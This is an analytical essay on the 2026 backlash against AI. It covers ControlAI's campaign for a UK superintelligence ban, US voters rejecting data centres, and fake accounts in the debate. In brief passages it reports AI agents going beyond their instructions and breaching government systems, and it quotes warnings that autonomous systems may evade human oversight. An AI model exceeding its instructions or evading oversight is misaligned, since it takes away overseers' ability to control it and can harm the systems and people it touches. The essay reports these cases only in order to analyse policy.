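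ControlAI went further in September 2026, when it published a letter in which more than 70 MPs and peers asked Andy Burnham, the prime minister, to back a ban on building superintelligence in Britain. The signatories included 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). They were willing to ask for something much more specific than the original statement. The letter and the statement may have different signatories, so comparing the numbers doesn't show how many of the statement's supporters were unwilling to back a ban.

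### What the support produced in Parliament

ControlAI has influenced parliamentary debate. On 29 January 2026, Lord Hunt opened a House of Lords debate on superintelligence by thanking ControlAI "for the support it is giving me", according to Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI*. In the Commons, politicians from several parties proposed an amendment that recognised superintelligence as a threat to national security. According to the effective altruists' post, it was the first proposed British legislation to do so.

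ControlAI also wrote a bill, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced on 8 September under the Ten Minute Rule. This rule lets a backbencher make a short speech in favour of a new law. According to *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, an article by the law firm Pinsent Masons, the bill would ban systems that could seriously damage national security because of their ability to overpower or evade human authorities. It would also restrict work that might lead to such systems, with fines or prison for offenders, and require the government to seek a worldwide ban.

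The definition depends on what a system could do, which may be hard to establish before anyone builds it. That is presumably why the bill also restricts earlier stages of development. But the more early work the bill covers, the more likely it is to affect research that would never have produced a superintelligence.

The government refused to support the bill. Private members' bills get so little parliamentary time that they rarely become law without government support, and a ban would be especially unlikely to do so. Such a bill can still attract publicity and give supporters a specific proposal to rally around, as the letter to Burnham shows.

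On 19 November, Ben Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP who had signed ControlAI's statement, was due to lead the first debate in the Commons chamber on regulating advanced AI. *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) reported that he planned to ask for binding rules and international cooperation, citing cases in which AI agents had breached government systems in Australia and the United States. ControlAI had helped to assemble the politicians for such a debate, and much of their material came from the AI companies' accidents.

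### The committee's call for a bill

Six days after Sobel introduced ControlAI's bill, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which he chairs, also called for AI legislation. The committee, which has members from both Houses, wanted a wide-ranging AI bill and a single regulator. The most dangerous uses would be illegal, and other high-risk systems would need approval in advance, according to the committee's *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026).

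Sobel links the two proposals, but that link does not prove that ControlAI was behind the committee's. The committee was mainly concerned with harms that already exist. Its full report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), discusses sexualised deepfakes, the profiling of prisoners, automated discipline at work and face recognition in public places, and concentrates on equality, privacy and people's ability to get redress. The committee also had plenty of other advice, as its inquiry, which began in July 2025, received more than 70 written submissions.

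The committee's plan is somewhat closer to the backlash's concerns than ControlAI's is. It calls for systems that significantly affect people to disclose when and how they use AI, which could include some kinds of labelling. But its main example of harmful AI content is the sexual deepfake, which is harmful regardless of image quality.

In its reply on 20 November, the government emphasised the role of existing regulators, such as those for data protection and equality. Breese (2026) had reported in October, in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, that the government was struggling to agree on how far new rules should go and which risks they should address.

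### Burnham's international principles

On 30 November, Burnham told the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs who question the prime minister, that AI was approaching a "dangerous tipping point". He feared that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. He said countries should agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems".

*We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four principles. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and intervene, developers should report risks and incidents, independent experts should check developers' work, and AI should serve good purposes and be kept from people who would misuse it. Burnham hopes to turn these into a "Manchester Compact" at the G20 summit that Britain will host in November 2027. He also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair.

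Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that when MPs asked about a dedicated British AI bill, Burnham indicated that international principles should come first. The government had no timetable for such a bill. This order makes sense because British rules cannot directly control what companies build in America or China, but international agreement could take years, and Burnham himself thinks the danger may be close. He conceded that countries might need to introduce safeguards before the summit.

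ControlAI's supporters got part of what they wanted. In a September letter, they had asked Burnham to use the G20 presidency to pursue an international agreement, and later that month he told the United Nations that he would. But the principles do not ban superintelligence, and the binding regulation that more than 100 politicians had asked for was still only a possibility.

### How much of this was ControlAI's doing

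The prime minister gave other reasons for his intervention. In *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, a transcript published by Byrne (2026), the MP who questioned him, Burnham said it had come from conversations with the AI companies, the AI Security Institute and other world leaders. The institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, had just sent him a letter warning that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it. Burnham also said that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. One recent attack, on the Department for Work and Pensions, appeared to have involved AI tools.

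Ministers were already responding to other events when ControlAI's bill appeared. On 7 September, the day before Sobel introduced the bill, the AI minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament that several AI agents had gone beyond their instructions over the summer. He said the incidents had come from OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI Security Institute itself (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*). In October, he announced further work on cyber defences and a specialist team to respond to major incidents (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial Intelligence Policy*). These measures would make sense as a response to the summer's incidents even without ControlAI.

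Other officials had raised the possibility of losing control of AI even earlier. In a question to the government in the Lords on 8 January, Lord Fairfax quoted a warning from the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, about autonomous systems that "may evade human oversight and control" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). A politician worried about superintelligence could have got the idea from the security services, a researcher or a newspaper.

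ControlAI may still have affected policy. It had briefed the prime minister's office by May, and politicians who had already heard its argument were probably quicker to see the summer's incidents as part of a larger danger. Burnham's account of his own reasons is weak evidence against its influence, because politicians rarely give lobbyists public credit. The evidence that ControlAI influenced what Parliament discussed, including a bill it wrote and a debate it supported, is much stronger than the evidence that it changed government policy.

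### Did the backlash produce ControlAI?

ControlAI began after people first complained about AI images but before "slop" became popular, so the backlash could in principle have come first, but little else connects the two. ControlAI recruited most of its political supporters through private meetings about extinction, and its emails from the public account for only a few signatures. It is less clear who pays for this work. A large donor would fit resource mobilisation theory, while thousands of small donations from people who found ControlAI on TikTok would give the seed claim some support.

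ControlAI's demands are further from the backlash than those of any other campaign in the IBTimes UK article. The bill concerns systems that could overpower a government, whereas people who complain about slop mostly want platforms to stop showing them bad videos. Some of ControlAI's email subscribers may well be angry about both, but they asked politicians to act only on the powerful systems.

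## Data centres, public opinion and elections

The campaigns in the IBTimes UK article have collected signatures and influenced debates, while Americans who oppose data centres have won elections. *Voters Reject Data Centers In 40 Of 41 Ballot Measures* (Williams, 2026) reports that voters in ten states decided 41 local measures about data centres on 3 November 2026, and that 40 results went against the industry. Opposition to data centres is the most successful part of the anti-AI movement, so it matters whether it grew out of the online backlash. Most opponents talk about electricity bills, water and noise.

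### How a local fight starts

A developer usually needs permission from a town or county to build a data centre in the United States. If the site is farmland, local officials may have to change the zoning rules that limit what can be built there, or grant a special permit. They publish a notice and hold a hearing. Neighbours often first learn of the project from the notice, although the developer may have been talking to officials for months.

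Residents who oppose a planned data centre form a group, often named after the place. When a developer proposed a data centre complex near Catlett, Virginia, in 2020, local people set up Protect Catlett. They spoke at public meetings, knocked on doors, and argued that the project would strain water and power supplies, make noise and destroy historic buildings. Supporters promised jobs and $20 million in local tax revenue, but the developer gave up the project.

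If officials approve a project anyway, opponents can go to court or try to replace the officials. Citizens for Fauquier County, a preservation group in the same part of Virginia, sued in 2023 to stop an Amazon data centre and later helped to vote out council members who had approved it. The group already had experience of planning disputes, having fought a dam and the lights outside fast-food restaurants.

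Opponents may also ask for a moratorium, a temporary ban that gives officials time to write permanent rules. A nervous council can accept this more easily than a permanent ban because it can decide later whether data centres are a good idea. But a moratorium often exempts projects that officials have already approved, as happened in one Utah county.

### The Stratos project

In spring 2026, Kevin O'Leary, a Canadian investor known from the television show *Shark Tank*, proposed a data centre complex called Stratos in Box Elder County, in northern Utah. The project area covered 40,000 acres, more than two and a half times the size of Manhattan, although the Utah Governor's Office said in its *FAQ on Stratos Project* that the buildings would occupy a fraction of it. The plans included up to 9 gigawatts of generating capacity.

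O'Leary's partner was the Military Installation Development Authority (MIDA), a state body that promotes economic development with a military element. The county's three commissioners said they learned of the project from MIDA on 25 March, according to a timeline by the Utah television station FOX 13. They held their first public meeting about it on 22 April, and MIDA's board approved the project area two days later.

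So many opponents came to a commission meeting on 27 April that the commissioners postponed their decision and moved the meeting to the county fairgrounds. More than 600 people attended on 4 May, with sheriff's deputies and state troopers present, and the local radio station KVNU described catcalls and chanting. The commissioners voted unanimously to let the project proceed, the Salt Lake Business Journal reported.

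Residents had trouble finding anyone who would take responsibility. Lee Perry, one of the commissioners, later said the county had little power to block the plans because it had no rules for data centres and had left much of its land unzoned. Governor Spencer Cox said he had no control over MIDA, although FOX 13 reported that the governor helps appoint its members.

O'Leary made things worse by attacking the opponents. The day after the vote, he claimed that 90% of the protesters had come by bus from outside Utah. On 11 May he accused three Utahns, two of them from the non-profit Alliance for a Better Utah, of working against national security, and suggested that China funded them. They denied it, and he gave no evidence for either claim. The Alliance's most recent public accounts showed that it spent less than $200,000 a year, including salaries.

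The opponents tried several ways to stop the project:

- **Water.** People filed nearly 4,000 formal protests against the developer's application for water rights. The developer withdrew the application and planned to submit a new one, to which the old protests would not apply, as Utah Public Radio (2026) explained.
- **A referendum.** On 8 May a new group, Box Elder Accountability Referendum (BEAR), filed papers to let voters overturn the commissioners' decision. The county attorney rejected all three applications, according to Cabrera (2026), in *Box Elder County residents won’t get to vote on data center referendum*, and BEAR went to court.
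- **A lawsuit.** In June the Alliance and five anonymous residents sued, alleging that MIDA and the county had violated people's rights, as Martin (2026), in *Lawsuit claims MIDA and Box Elder County violated rights*, reported.

The referendum case depends partly on whether the county's approval was a new law or an "administrative" decision, in which officials merely apply existing law. American voters can generally use a referendum to overturn a new law, but not an administrative decision. In August the county and O'Leary asked a judge to dismiss BEAR's case (Winslow, 2026, *O'Leary, Box Elder County ask for dismissal of lawsuit over citizen referendum*). The case was still pending in mid-September. *A fight over one word* (Banta, 2026) explains that it also depends on whether state law made the county's approval "irrevocable".

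Political pressure worked faster. On 4 June O'Leary agreed to shrink the project by 20,000 acres after demands from Stuart Adams, the president of the Utah Senate and chair of MIDA. *Kevin O’Leary says he’ll shrink the Box Elder data center* (Harris, 2026) reported that Adams had faced a backlash for supporting the project. The Utah Senate's *O’Leary Concedes to President Adams’ Demands* (2026) called this a 75% reduction, although 20,000 acres is half of the original 40,000. The two figures may refer to different areas.

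Adams lost that month's Republican primary despite the concession. On election night Stephanie Hollist led Adams by about 1,200 votes, with 43% to 35%, and a third candidate had 22%, FOX 13 reported. Perry and a fellow commissioner, Boyd Bingham, also lost. Their challengers had nearly 54% and nearly 52% in a partial count reported by Utah News Dispatch.

Perry said in FOX 13's *Box Elder data center campus claims two casualties* that the vote had cost him the election, but that he would vote the same way again and push back harder against the state. Adams's defeat is harder to explain. Taylor Morgan, a public affairs consultant quoted in KSL's *How a data center helped topple one of Utah's most powerful lawmakers*, also mentioned fights over redistricting and public-sector unions. The year before, both parties had criticized Adams over claims that he helped influence a new law inspired by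 a criminal case against his step-granddaughter. Adams represented Layton, in a different county, so many of the people who voted against him did not live near the site.

Marchant (2026) reported in *After data center controversy* that the commission got two new members in November. A BEAR member exaggerated in telling KSL that "everybody who touched the data center went down"; Tyler Vincent, who chaired the commission and voted the same way, remains on it.

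In June the commissioners had approved a 180-day moratorium on new data centres but exempted Stratos, according to KSL's *Box Elder County Commissioners approve data-center moratorium; Stratos project exempt*. On 2 December 2026 they replaced it with a permanent ban on large data centres outside the county's towns. New data centres there must use less than 10 megawatts of power and less than 10 acre-feet of water a year. Stratos would use perhaps 100 times that much water. KSL's *After Stratos controversy, Box Elder County leaders ban big data centers* gives its power supply as up to 7.5 "megawatts", but this must mean gigawatts, since 7.5 megawatts would be within the new limit. A supply of 7.5 gigawatts would be 750 times the limit.

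Stratos is also exempt from the ban. Its opponents helped remove three politicians, shrank the site and made another project like it almost impossible in the county. But O'Leary can still build Stratos if it survives the remaining legal challenges.

Some opponents have used threats or intimidation. Box Elder officials reported threats after the May vote, according to the Box Elder News Journal's *Stratos fallout continues as referendum effort emerges, other questions remain*. In Salem, the developer's representatives left a council meeting on a $5.1 billion proposal after learning that protesters outside had brought a guillotine. BEAR, the main organised group in Box Elder County, used a referendum petition and the courts.

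### How many projects opponents have stopped

National totals usually come from Data Center Watch, a research project run by the AI security company 10a Labs. It counts projects that developers cancelled or postponed after local opposition and adds up their planned value. It sells its reports to people worried about political risk, so it benefits when that risk looks serious.

| Period | Projects | Planned value |
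|---|---|---|
| Two years covered by the first report | Not stated | $64 billion |
| January to March 2026 | At least 75 | About $130 billion |
| April to June 2026 | 45 | $68 billion |

These figures come from Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed* and *Q1 2026* (2026), and TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). The totals combine blocked and delayed projects, which exaggerates what opponents have achieved, because a developer that starts building late loses time and money but still builds the data centre. In the first report, delayed projects made up $46 billion of the $64 billion, or 72%.

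The second-quarter total was also about half the first-quarter total, so disruption did not rise steadily through the year. For the third quarter, *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) reported that $64 billion in planned investment had stopped. This figure matches the total in Data Center Watch's first report but covers a different period. It may also count only cancellations, in which case it would be a bigger setback for developers than the previous quarter's $68 billion.

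Public opposition doesn't cause every data centre cancellation. Developers also cancel projects because they can't get electricity, customers or loans, and they may cite "community opposition" as a convenient explanation for a plan that was already in trouble. In Utah, the developer has not withdrawn despite enormous opposition.

State governments have started to intervene as well. By July 2026, legislators in 15 states had introduced bills to limit data centres or impose moratoriums. One bill had passed, six had failed, and Maine's governor, Janet Mills, had vetoed a moratorium in April. The rest were undecided.

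New York introduced the first statewide moratorium on 14 July, when Governor Kathy Hochul paused certain environmental permits for data centres that could use 50 megawatts or more. On 10 August, Governor Greg Abbott of Texas paused new approvals until the state had audited connections to its electricity grid. Both measures are narrower than the word "moratorium" may suggest.

Many towns and cities have adopted restrictions of their own. Seattle approved a one-year moratorium in June, and the council in Holyoke, Massachusetts, voted 9–4 to ban AI data centres that use more than 12 megawatts. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) reports that governments are increasingly acting before anyone has proposed a project. Acting early makes sense after Stratos, where the county had no rules ready when the developer arrived.

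### What people tell pollsters

In March 2026 the polling company Gallup found that 70% of Americans opposed new AI data centres in their neighbourhood. In another poll, in June 2025, only 14% said they would support one in their community. Both polls found local data centres unpopular, but the questions differed and some people have no opinion, so the figures don't show how opposition changed between the two dates.

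Gallup asked about data centres in respondents' own neighbourhoods. Someone can use ChatGPT every day and still oppose a data centre across the road, so the result helps to explain the local votes but does not show that 70% of Americans oppose AI.

Deltapoll interviewed 2,055 British adults in June 2026 for King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026), and 42% said they deliberately limited their use of AI. The most common reasons were concern about privacy, security and compliance (29%) and a preference for their existing ways of working (22%), neither of which is about bad pictures or videos.

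Still, this only indirectly measures how much people care about slop. The question was about using AI tools, whereas most complaints about slop are about things other people made. Someone could hate AI cat videos and have no reason to limit their own use of a chatbot.

Of the people surveyed, 70% said that avoiding AI would be difficult or impossible even if they wanted to. The Reddit users who kept pressing "not interested" had the same problem.

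British opinion of AI is slowly getting worse. The share of adults who thought AI had more risks than benefits rose from 48% in October 2023 to 52% in June 2026, while the share who saw more benefits fell from 38% to 34%. Mentions of "AI slop" grew many times over in that period, so any effect the backlash had on overall opinion was modest. Younger people were more likely both to use AI regularly and to limit their use, which suggests that the critics are not mainly people who have never tried it.

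### What happened in the midterms

The ballot measures of November 2026 are the best evidence of how Americans vote on data centres, because people were deciding that question alone. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) reports that CNBC counted 41 local measures in ten states and that Bloomberg found only one town voted in favour of data centres. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) gives a similar total.

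However, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reported votes in 13 states. Different definitions may explain the discrepancy. Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026) includes outright bans and limits on power use, but also votes on a single site and non-binding advisory questions, which a stricter list would leave out. Redbud Consulting also had to work out what each "yes" meant, since on some ballots it restricted data centres and on others it allowed them.

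The 41 places are not a fair sample of American towns. A measure usually reaches the ballot because residents have campaigned for it or officials already see a problem, so towns that are happy with their data centres are less likely to vote on them. Winning 40 out of 41 is still remarkable, because many local campaigns collect enough signatures for a vote and then lose it.

Ohio had some of the most decisive results. A bipartisan group called Conserve Ohio supported campaigns in ten cities and villages to amend their charters, the local equivalent of constitutions, to restrict very large data centres. All ten amendments passed, and a co-founder told Ruddock that several won more than 70% of the vote. A council normally cannot undo a charter amendment alone, so these restrictions should be harder to remove than an ordinary zoning rule.

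Several candidates who had campaigned against data centres also won:

| State | Winner | Position on data centres |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | James Talarico, senator | End their exemption from sales tax |
| Texas | Gina Hinojosa, governor | Pause them until legislators can pass restrictions |
| Georgia | Keisha Lance Bottoms, governor | Pause construction across the state |
| Maine | Hannah Pingree, governor | Pause construction across the state |
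| Michigan | Abdul El-Sayed, senator | Regulate the industry nationally |

Tax was a strong argument in Texas, where the research group Good Jobs First put the projected cost of the sales tax exemption at almost $3.3 billion. An organiser in El Paso told Ruddock that rural voters had noticed the state giving billions to data centres while closing their schools. In Georgia, Democrats took control of the commission that regulates electricity companies for the first time since 1996. They had won two of its five seats in 2025, when anger about bills was a major issue, and won a third in November 2026.

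These victories can't all be credited to data centres. All five winners in the table are Democrats, and Ruddock, who wrote an opinion article sympathetic to the opponents, accepts that voters were also thinking about grocery prices, corruption and immigration raids. Hinojosa beat Abbott even though Abbott had already announced his own pause. But the issue matters to Republican voters too, since it helped defeat candidates in Utah's Republican primary.

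The AI industry spent heavily in these elections. Leading the Future, a political fund, and its affiliates spent millions of dollars on races from South Carolina to Arizona. The fund's donors include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. One affiliate, Build American AI, concentrated on Ohio, and Ruddock cites an analysis that found at least $2.54 million of television advertising by a group supporting AI data centres. Ruddock thinks the industry got little for its money. Anthropic funded the other side, giving $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want safeguards on AI, but the dispute over safeguards is mainly about rules for AI models, not local construction.

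These results fit poorly with a simple version of resource mobilisation theory, in which the side with more money should usually do better. But McCarthy and Zald also counted volunteers and existing networks as resources, and in a village those can matter more than television advertising. Residents can see the proposed site from the road, and they already know many of the people whose votes they need.

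### Can a zoning dispute restrain AI?

Some critics of AI think the effort that goes into fighting data centres would be better spent elsewhere. The *New York Times* columnist David Wallace-Wells called data centres "a distraction". He asked how fighting over where to put them would address the fear that a few wealthy technologists are designing a future in which many people are obsolete.

David Karpf, who studies political communication at George Washington University, replied in his newsletter that the fights are a "bankshot", meaning an indirect route to the target. He agrees that energy use is not one of his ten biggest worries about AI. His argument has several steps:

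1. AI companies depend on investors who believe that AI is inevitable and will transform the world soon.
2. To maintain that belief, the companies need a steady flow of new products, successes and confident predictions.
3. Local opposition delays the data centres they need, which slows them down.
4. Investors lose confidence, and what Karpf considers a financial bubble bursts.
5. The people who run the companies lose political power, and the public gains more say over how they build and use AI.

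Karpf also has a simpler argument that doesn't depend on a crash. He thinks the federal government won't listen to AI's critics, but a county commissioner might. He compares zoning to copyright law, which people use to get fake sexual images of themselves taken down because websites respond to copyright complaints faster than to reports of harassment. Zoning wasn't designed to control AI, but it is a tool that ordinary people can use.

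The Utah primary supports this second argument. A few thousand voters removed the president of the state Senate, which mockery on TikTok has not done. Local action can therefore make politicians take notice. But the politicians mostly responded with rules about land, water and electricity, so they won't necessarily regulate what AI does.

A developer who loses one site can look for another. In Arizona, the developer Tract withdrew a $14 billion project after local authorities blocked the rezoning, then announced a revised project near Buckeye's airport with the mayor's support. If most blocked projects move like this, opposition raises costs without slowing the industry very much. Data Center Watch's totals don't show how often this happens, because they count what opponents disrupted in one place, not what developers later built elsewhere.

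A crash might also fail to produce better rules. Karpf reasonably says a collapse like the dot-com crash of 2000 would be better than a larger one later. But Amazon survived that crash, Google grew rapidly after it, and both became far more powerful. AI companies with enough cash could also become more powerful by buying their rivals cheaply.

Even a successful local ban on data centres cannot regulate how people use AI. Residents will still see AI videos generated elsewhere, and their employers can still use AI to replace them. Only a state or national government can make rules about those things. Karpf accepts that zoning is an imperfect tool, so the disagreement is about whether these local fights lead people towards broader regulation or use up energy they might have put into it.

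A shortage of data centres could, however, help people who dislike slop. OpenAI closed Sora partly to free computing power for other work. If computing power became scarcer, other companies might make similar choices, and free video generators would be an obvious cut. A shortage would do less to reduce AI-generated text and images, which take less computing power to produce. It would do nothing about the powerful systems that worry ControlAI, since companies would probably protect those first.

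### Local groups and the online backlash

The oldest groups opposing data centres cannot have come from anger about AI slop. Protect Catlett formed in 2020, two years before the image generators of 2022. At that time, data centres mostly stored files and ran websites. Most of the groups are much newer. Data Center Watch's first report found at least 142 groups in 24 states. There were 396 at the end of 2025 and 833 three months later, according to Fortune (2026).

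That growth came after "AI slop" had become a common complaint, so the timing is consistent with the seed claim for most groups. But AI companies were also proposing many more data centres, and residents' groups tend to form where someone wants to build one. The AI boom probably caused both the slop and the construction, and people objected to both.

The organisers' backgrounds fit this explanation better than the seed claim. Mahoney describes the November results as part of a years-long fight by Black environmental organisers. Preservationists in Fauquier County had been fighting developers since before the AI boom, and the Alliance for a Better Utah was an established non-profit. BEAR was new, but its founders were responding to a vote by their own county commission. No account of these disputes traces a group to #AISlop or to an anti-AI forum, although some members may well have used both.

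The groups' demands have little to do with slop either. Data Center Watch's first report lists higher utility bills, water use, noise, property values and the loss of green space as common concerns. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) adds local control. These concerns are not prominent online. Among the hostile videos that Free Systems analysed, those about energy and data centres drew far fewer views than those about harm to artists. If the online backlash had produced the local groups, the subjects most popular online should appear more often in their campaigns.

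Karpf believes that a broader hatred of AI lies behind many of these fights, and that people direct it at data centres because they have no other outlet. His students told him all semester that they used AI and hated it. This may be true of some residents too, but students in Washington are a poor guide to what ranchers in Utah think. A survey could test the idea by asking people whether they would accept a factory on the same site that was as large and used as much water.

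The backlash may have helped less directly, by making data centres seem less worthwhile. People put up with power stations and motorways partly because they can see what they get in return. It is harder to persuade residents to accept higher bills and a constant hum if they think a data centre's main product is AI-generated cat videos.

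## Fake and commercial accounts in the anti-AI conversation

Fake accounts have joined the debate over data centres, but the Chinese ones that investigators have described in detail reached almost nobody, and the ones in Bangladesh seem to be trying to make money. Several investors and politicians went further as opposition to data centres grew in 2026, saying that much of it was fake, foreign or both.

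Accusers often call this activity "coordinated", a word that covers three different things. In open campaigning, an organisation identifies itself and asks supporters to post the same message, as the Human Artistry Campaign did when creators filled their accounts with static on the same day. A content farm runs many pages with one message only to earn advertising or platform payments. In a covert state operation, a government or its contractor runs accounts made to look like those of ordinary citizens. In all three cases, someone scrolling through a feed may see many accounts making the same point in similar words.

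### How investigators tell them apart

Investigators look for signs that accounts have a common operator and are hiding it.

| Sign | What it suggests | What it can't prove |
|---|---|---|
| Pages share a contact address, an administrator or a login location | One person or company runs them | Who is paying, or why |
| Accounts appear or post at the same time | Somebody planned it, if nothing in the news explains it | Deception, since open campaigns also post together |
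| Accounts publish the same text or pictures | The material has a common source | A common operator, since strangers copy successful posts |
| An old account suddenly changes its subject or nationality | Somebody bought, stole or repurposed it | Whether the new operator works for a state or a business |
| Accounts mostly like and repost one another | Somebody is faking popularity | That anyone else saw the posts |

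Some of the best evidence is visible only to the platforms. Renée DiResta, who co-wrote the study of AI images on Facebook, used to analyse networks that platforms had removed. She explains in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* that a platform can see IP addresses (which give a rough location), login patterns and devices. These may show that a network operates from China, but not who runs it or whether the government ordered it. Outside researchers lack these records, but they can follow an operation across several platforms.

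Typing habits can also help reveal who runs an account. The social media analysis company Graphika found accounts that claimed to belong to American voters but used full-width punctuation, the wide commas and full stops that Chinese-language keyboards produce. Graphika's *The #Americans - Season 2*, published in October 2026, links these accounts to Spamouflage, a long-running Chinese influence operation. Many Americans type on Chinese keyboards, so the punctuation alone would be weak evidence. Graphika also relied on the accounts' histories, which included attacks on a Chinese dissident and the Falun Gong spiritual group.

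Even several signs of coordination together may not prove that accounts are linked. *Pundit by Prompt* (Sadek and Turner, 2026), another Graphika report, describes more than 300 accounts and channels that posted AI-generated commentators or deepfakes of real public figures. Many used the same invented faces to discuss the same subjects, and pro-China commentary was a recurring theme. But Sadek and Turner could not identify the operators or confirm that the accounts were linked, and they thought some might be run for money.

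States and businesses can use the same suppliers. *#PuppetMaster* (Fulde-Hardy, 2026) traced fake Facebook accounts in a Spamouflage operation to a seller in Bangladesh. A state could therefore be behind a page run from Bangladesh, but the page's location is not evidence of state involvement.

### Anti-AI slop

In March 2026, AI-generated pictures of the American countryside began spreading on Facebook with the message that data centres would ruin it, according to The Atlantic's *The Rise of Anti-AI AI Slop*. 404 Media found hundreds of pages publishing such images, with names like "Life in Texas" and "Life Is Idaho".

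One popular picture shows a huge field where a farmer has supposedly mowed a message refusing to give up an inch of it to a data centre. The pages adapt the picture for each state. Kentucky's version mentions bourbon and horses, and Michigan's has a water tower labelled "Michigan". A commenter on the Kentucky page said that, according to Facebook, every farmer in every state had done this.

The captions are just as interchangeable. The Atlantic found posts praising Indiana and Kentucky for the same quiet country roads, old barns and peaceful sunsets. Some operators posted images with obvious errors. One picture still had the words "Here's a Michigan version in the same style" at the top, and another showed Pennsylvania under a New York flag. In a picture of a Texas protest, someone holds a sign reading "PRESERVE BEFORE CLOUDS".

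Some pages alter real stories. Delsia Bare and her mother turned down $26 million for their farmland in Kentucky, where a developer wanted to build a data centre. A Facebook page for fans of the University of Alabama's football team moved the story to Alabama and praised "Alabama pride". It gave the wrong acreage and used an AI-generated image of Bare that 404 Media thought was based on local news coverage. The post had only 56 likes, though many of the other images had thousands. Another page got the facts right but replaced the women with an invented couple holding two children.

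Nobody has publicly identified the people behind these pages. 404 Media wrote to several of them, and to an email address many of them shared, but got no reply. The shared address suggests one operator runs a group of pages. Axios' *China fueling U.S. data center resistance, AI groups claim* (2026) reports that a page called "Indiana Life" was based in Bangladesh and had 44,000 followers, and that a similar page covered Kansas. Dina Sadek, the Graphika analyst who co-wrote *Pundit by Prompt*, said in WIRED's *China Didn’t Make People Hate Data Centers* that such pages often have administrators in Bangladesh and may exist only to make money.

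Money is the most likely explanation, since other content farms switched from posting about Jesus to posting about Elon Musk for the same reason. Michael Whitesides of Local Progress, a non-profit that works with local elected officials, told 404 Media that the change of subject shows how uncontroversial opposition to data centres has become. That is plausible, but farms can also earn money from angry comments, so likes and shares don't reliably measure public opinion.

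Real opponents of data centres also share AI-generated material. The Atlantic looked through dozens of local Facebook groups and found it in almost every one. One woman worried that data centres use human stem cells, citing an AI search summary that made one Australian start-up's experiment sound like common practice. On Long Island, an inaccurate AI summary started a rumour about a new data centre. Residents planned a protest, with a flyer that also looked AI-generated, before a town supervisor corrected the rumour.

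Defenders of the AI industry are therefore right that some of the online opposition is AI-generated. But the Long Island residents who had believed a false summary were real people, and they didn't want a data centre.

### The Chinese accounts found by OpenAI and X

On 10 June 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned two groups of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) calls the first group "Data Center Bandwagon". Its operators wrote their prompts in Chinese and used VPNs, which disguise a user's location. They asked ChatGPT for short English comments and comic strips blaming data centres for higher electricity bills. Accounts on X that were probably fake then posted the results beside links to genuine news stories.

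OpenAI thinks the operators worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. That makes some connection to the Chinese state likely, but doesn't show that the national government ordered the campaign.

The second group produced cartoons criticising President Trump's tariffs and American technology policy. OpenAI connected it to X accounts that falsely claimed their ChatGPT data had been stolen. Accounts from both sets quoted the same unrelated post within a few hours of one another. All the accounts that quoted it were created in late 2025 and had few or no followers. Any one of these facts could be a coincidence, but together they are fairly strong evidence that the same operation ran both sets.

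Most of the posts received little or no attention. OpenAI put the activity in the lowest category of the Breakout Scale, which ranks influence operations by how far they spread. The company has an interest in the matter, because it needs data centres and benefits if opposition to them looks foreign. It was also the target of the false claims about stolen data. Its finding that the campaign failed is more believable because an alarming success would have suited it better.

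On 27 August, X announced that it had found a "bot farm" of about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, of which 200 (0.1%) had posted about AI and energy policy. X did not say what the other accounts were doing or how many people had seen the posts. Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026) points out that X's owner, Elon Musk, depends on data centres for his AI businesses.

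Darren Linvill, who co-directs Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub, examined X's claim that Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. One of X's screenshots contained the obscure hashtag #capacityauction, which refers to auctions that help set the price of electricity supply. Linvill searched for it in an archive that includes suspended X accounts, according to TNW's *X said Chinese bots fuelled the data centre backlash. A researcher checked*. He found 90 posts, all from January, and at least 59 accounts with no engagement. "No real humans saw these posts about data centers," he said.

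A search for one hashtag would miss any account that didn't use it, so Linvill may not have found all 200. But X has the complete records and has published nothing to show that the accounts the search missed did better. X's announcement had 3.2 million views, which suggests that far more people read about the fake posts than saw one.

OpenAI and X had also found much the same thing. Linvill recognised some of the posts in X's announcement from OpenAI's June report, and called the two "very, very clearly connected". Treating them as separate discoveries overstates the size of the Chinese effort.

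Chris Stewart, a former congressman who founded Public First Action, told Deseret News that "it's not just 200; it's probably 200,000". X's announcement doesn't support his estimate of 200,000. Stewart still thought it would be a mistake to tell a community that China had duped it, because some of the residents' concerns were real.

Such operations usually fail, but they can get lucky. DiResta cites data that Twitter released in 2022 on six Chinese and Iranian networks that had targeted that year's American midterms. Of the networks' 705,864 tweets, 84% received no likes, but the most successful one drew more than 31,000 engagements.

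### Graphika's accounts and Alethea's count

Graphika identified 119 fake accounts on ten platforms and linked the accounts to Spamouflage, a Chinese operation, according to *China-Linked Bot Farm Spread Anti-Data Center Content, X And OpenAI Find* (2026), a short radio news article. The accounts posted AI-generated messages and images about AI, data centres and technological competition with China. The article gives no audience figures. Graphika sells monitoring services, so it has a reason to find threats, but Sadek told WIRED in June that "domestic US actors are leading the online anti-data center conversation".

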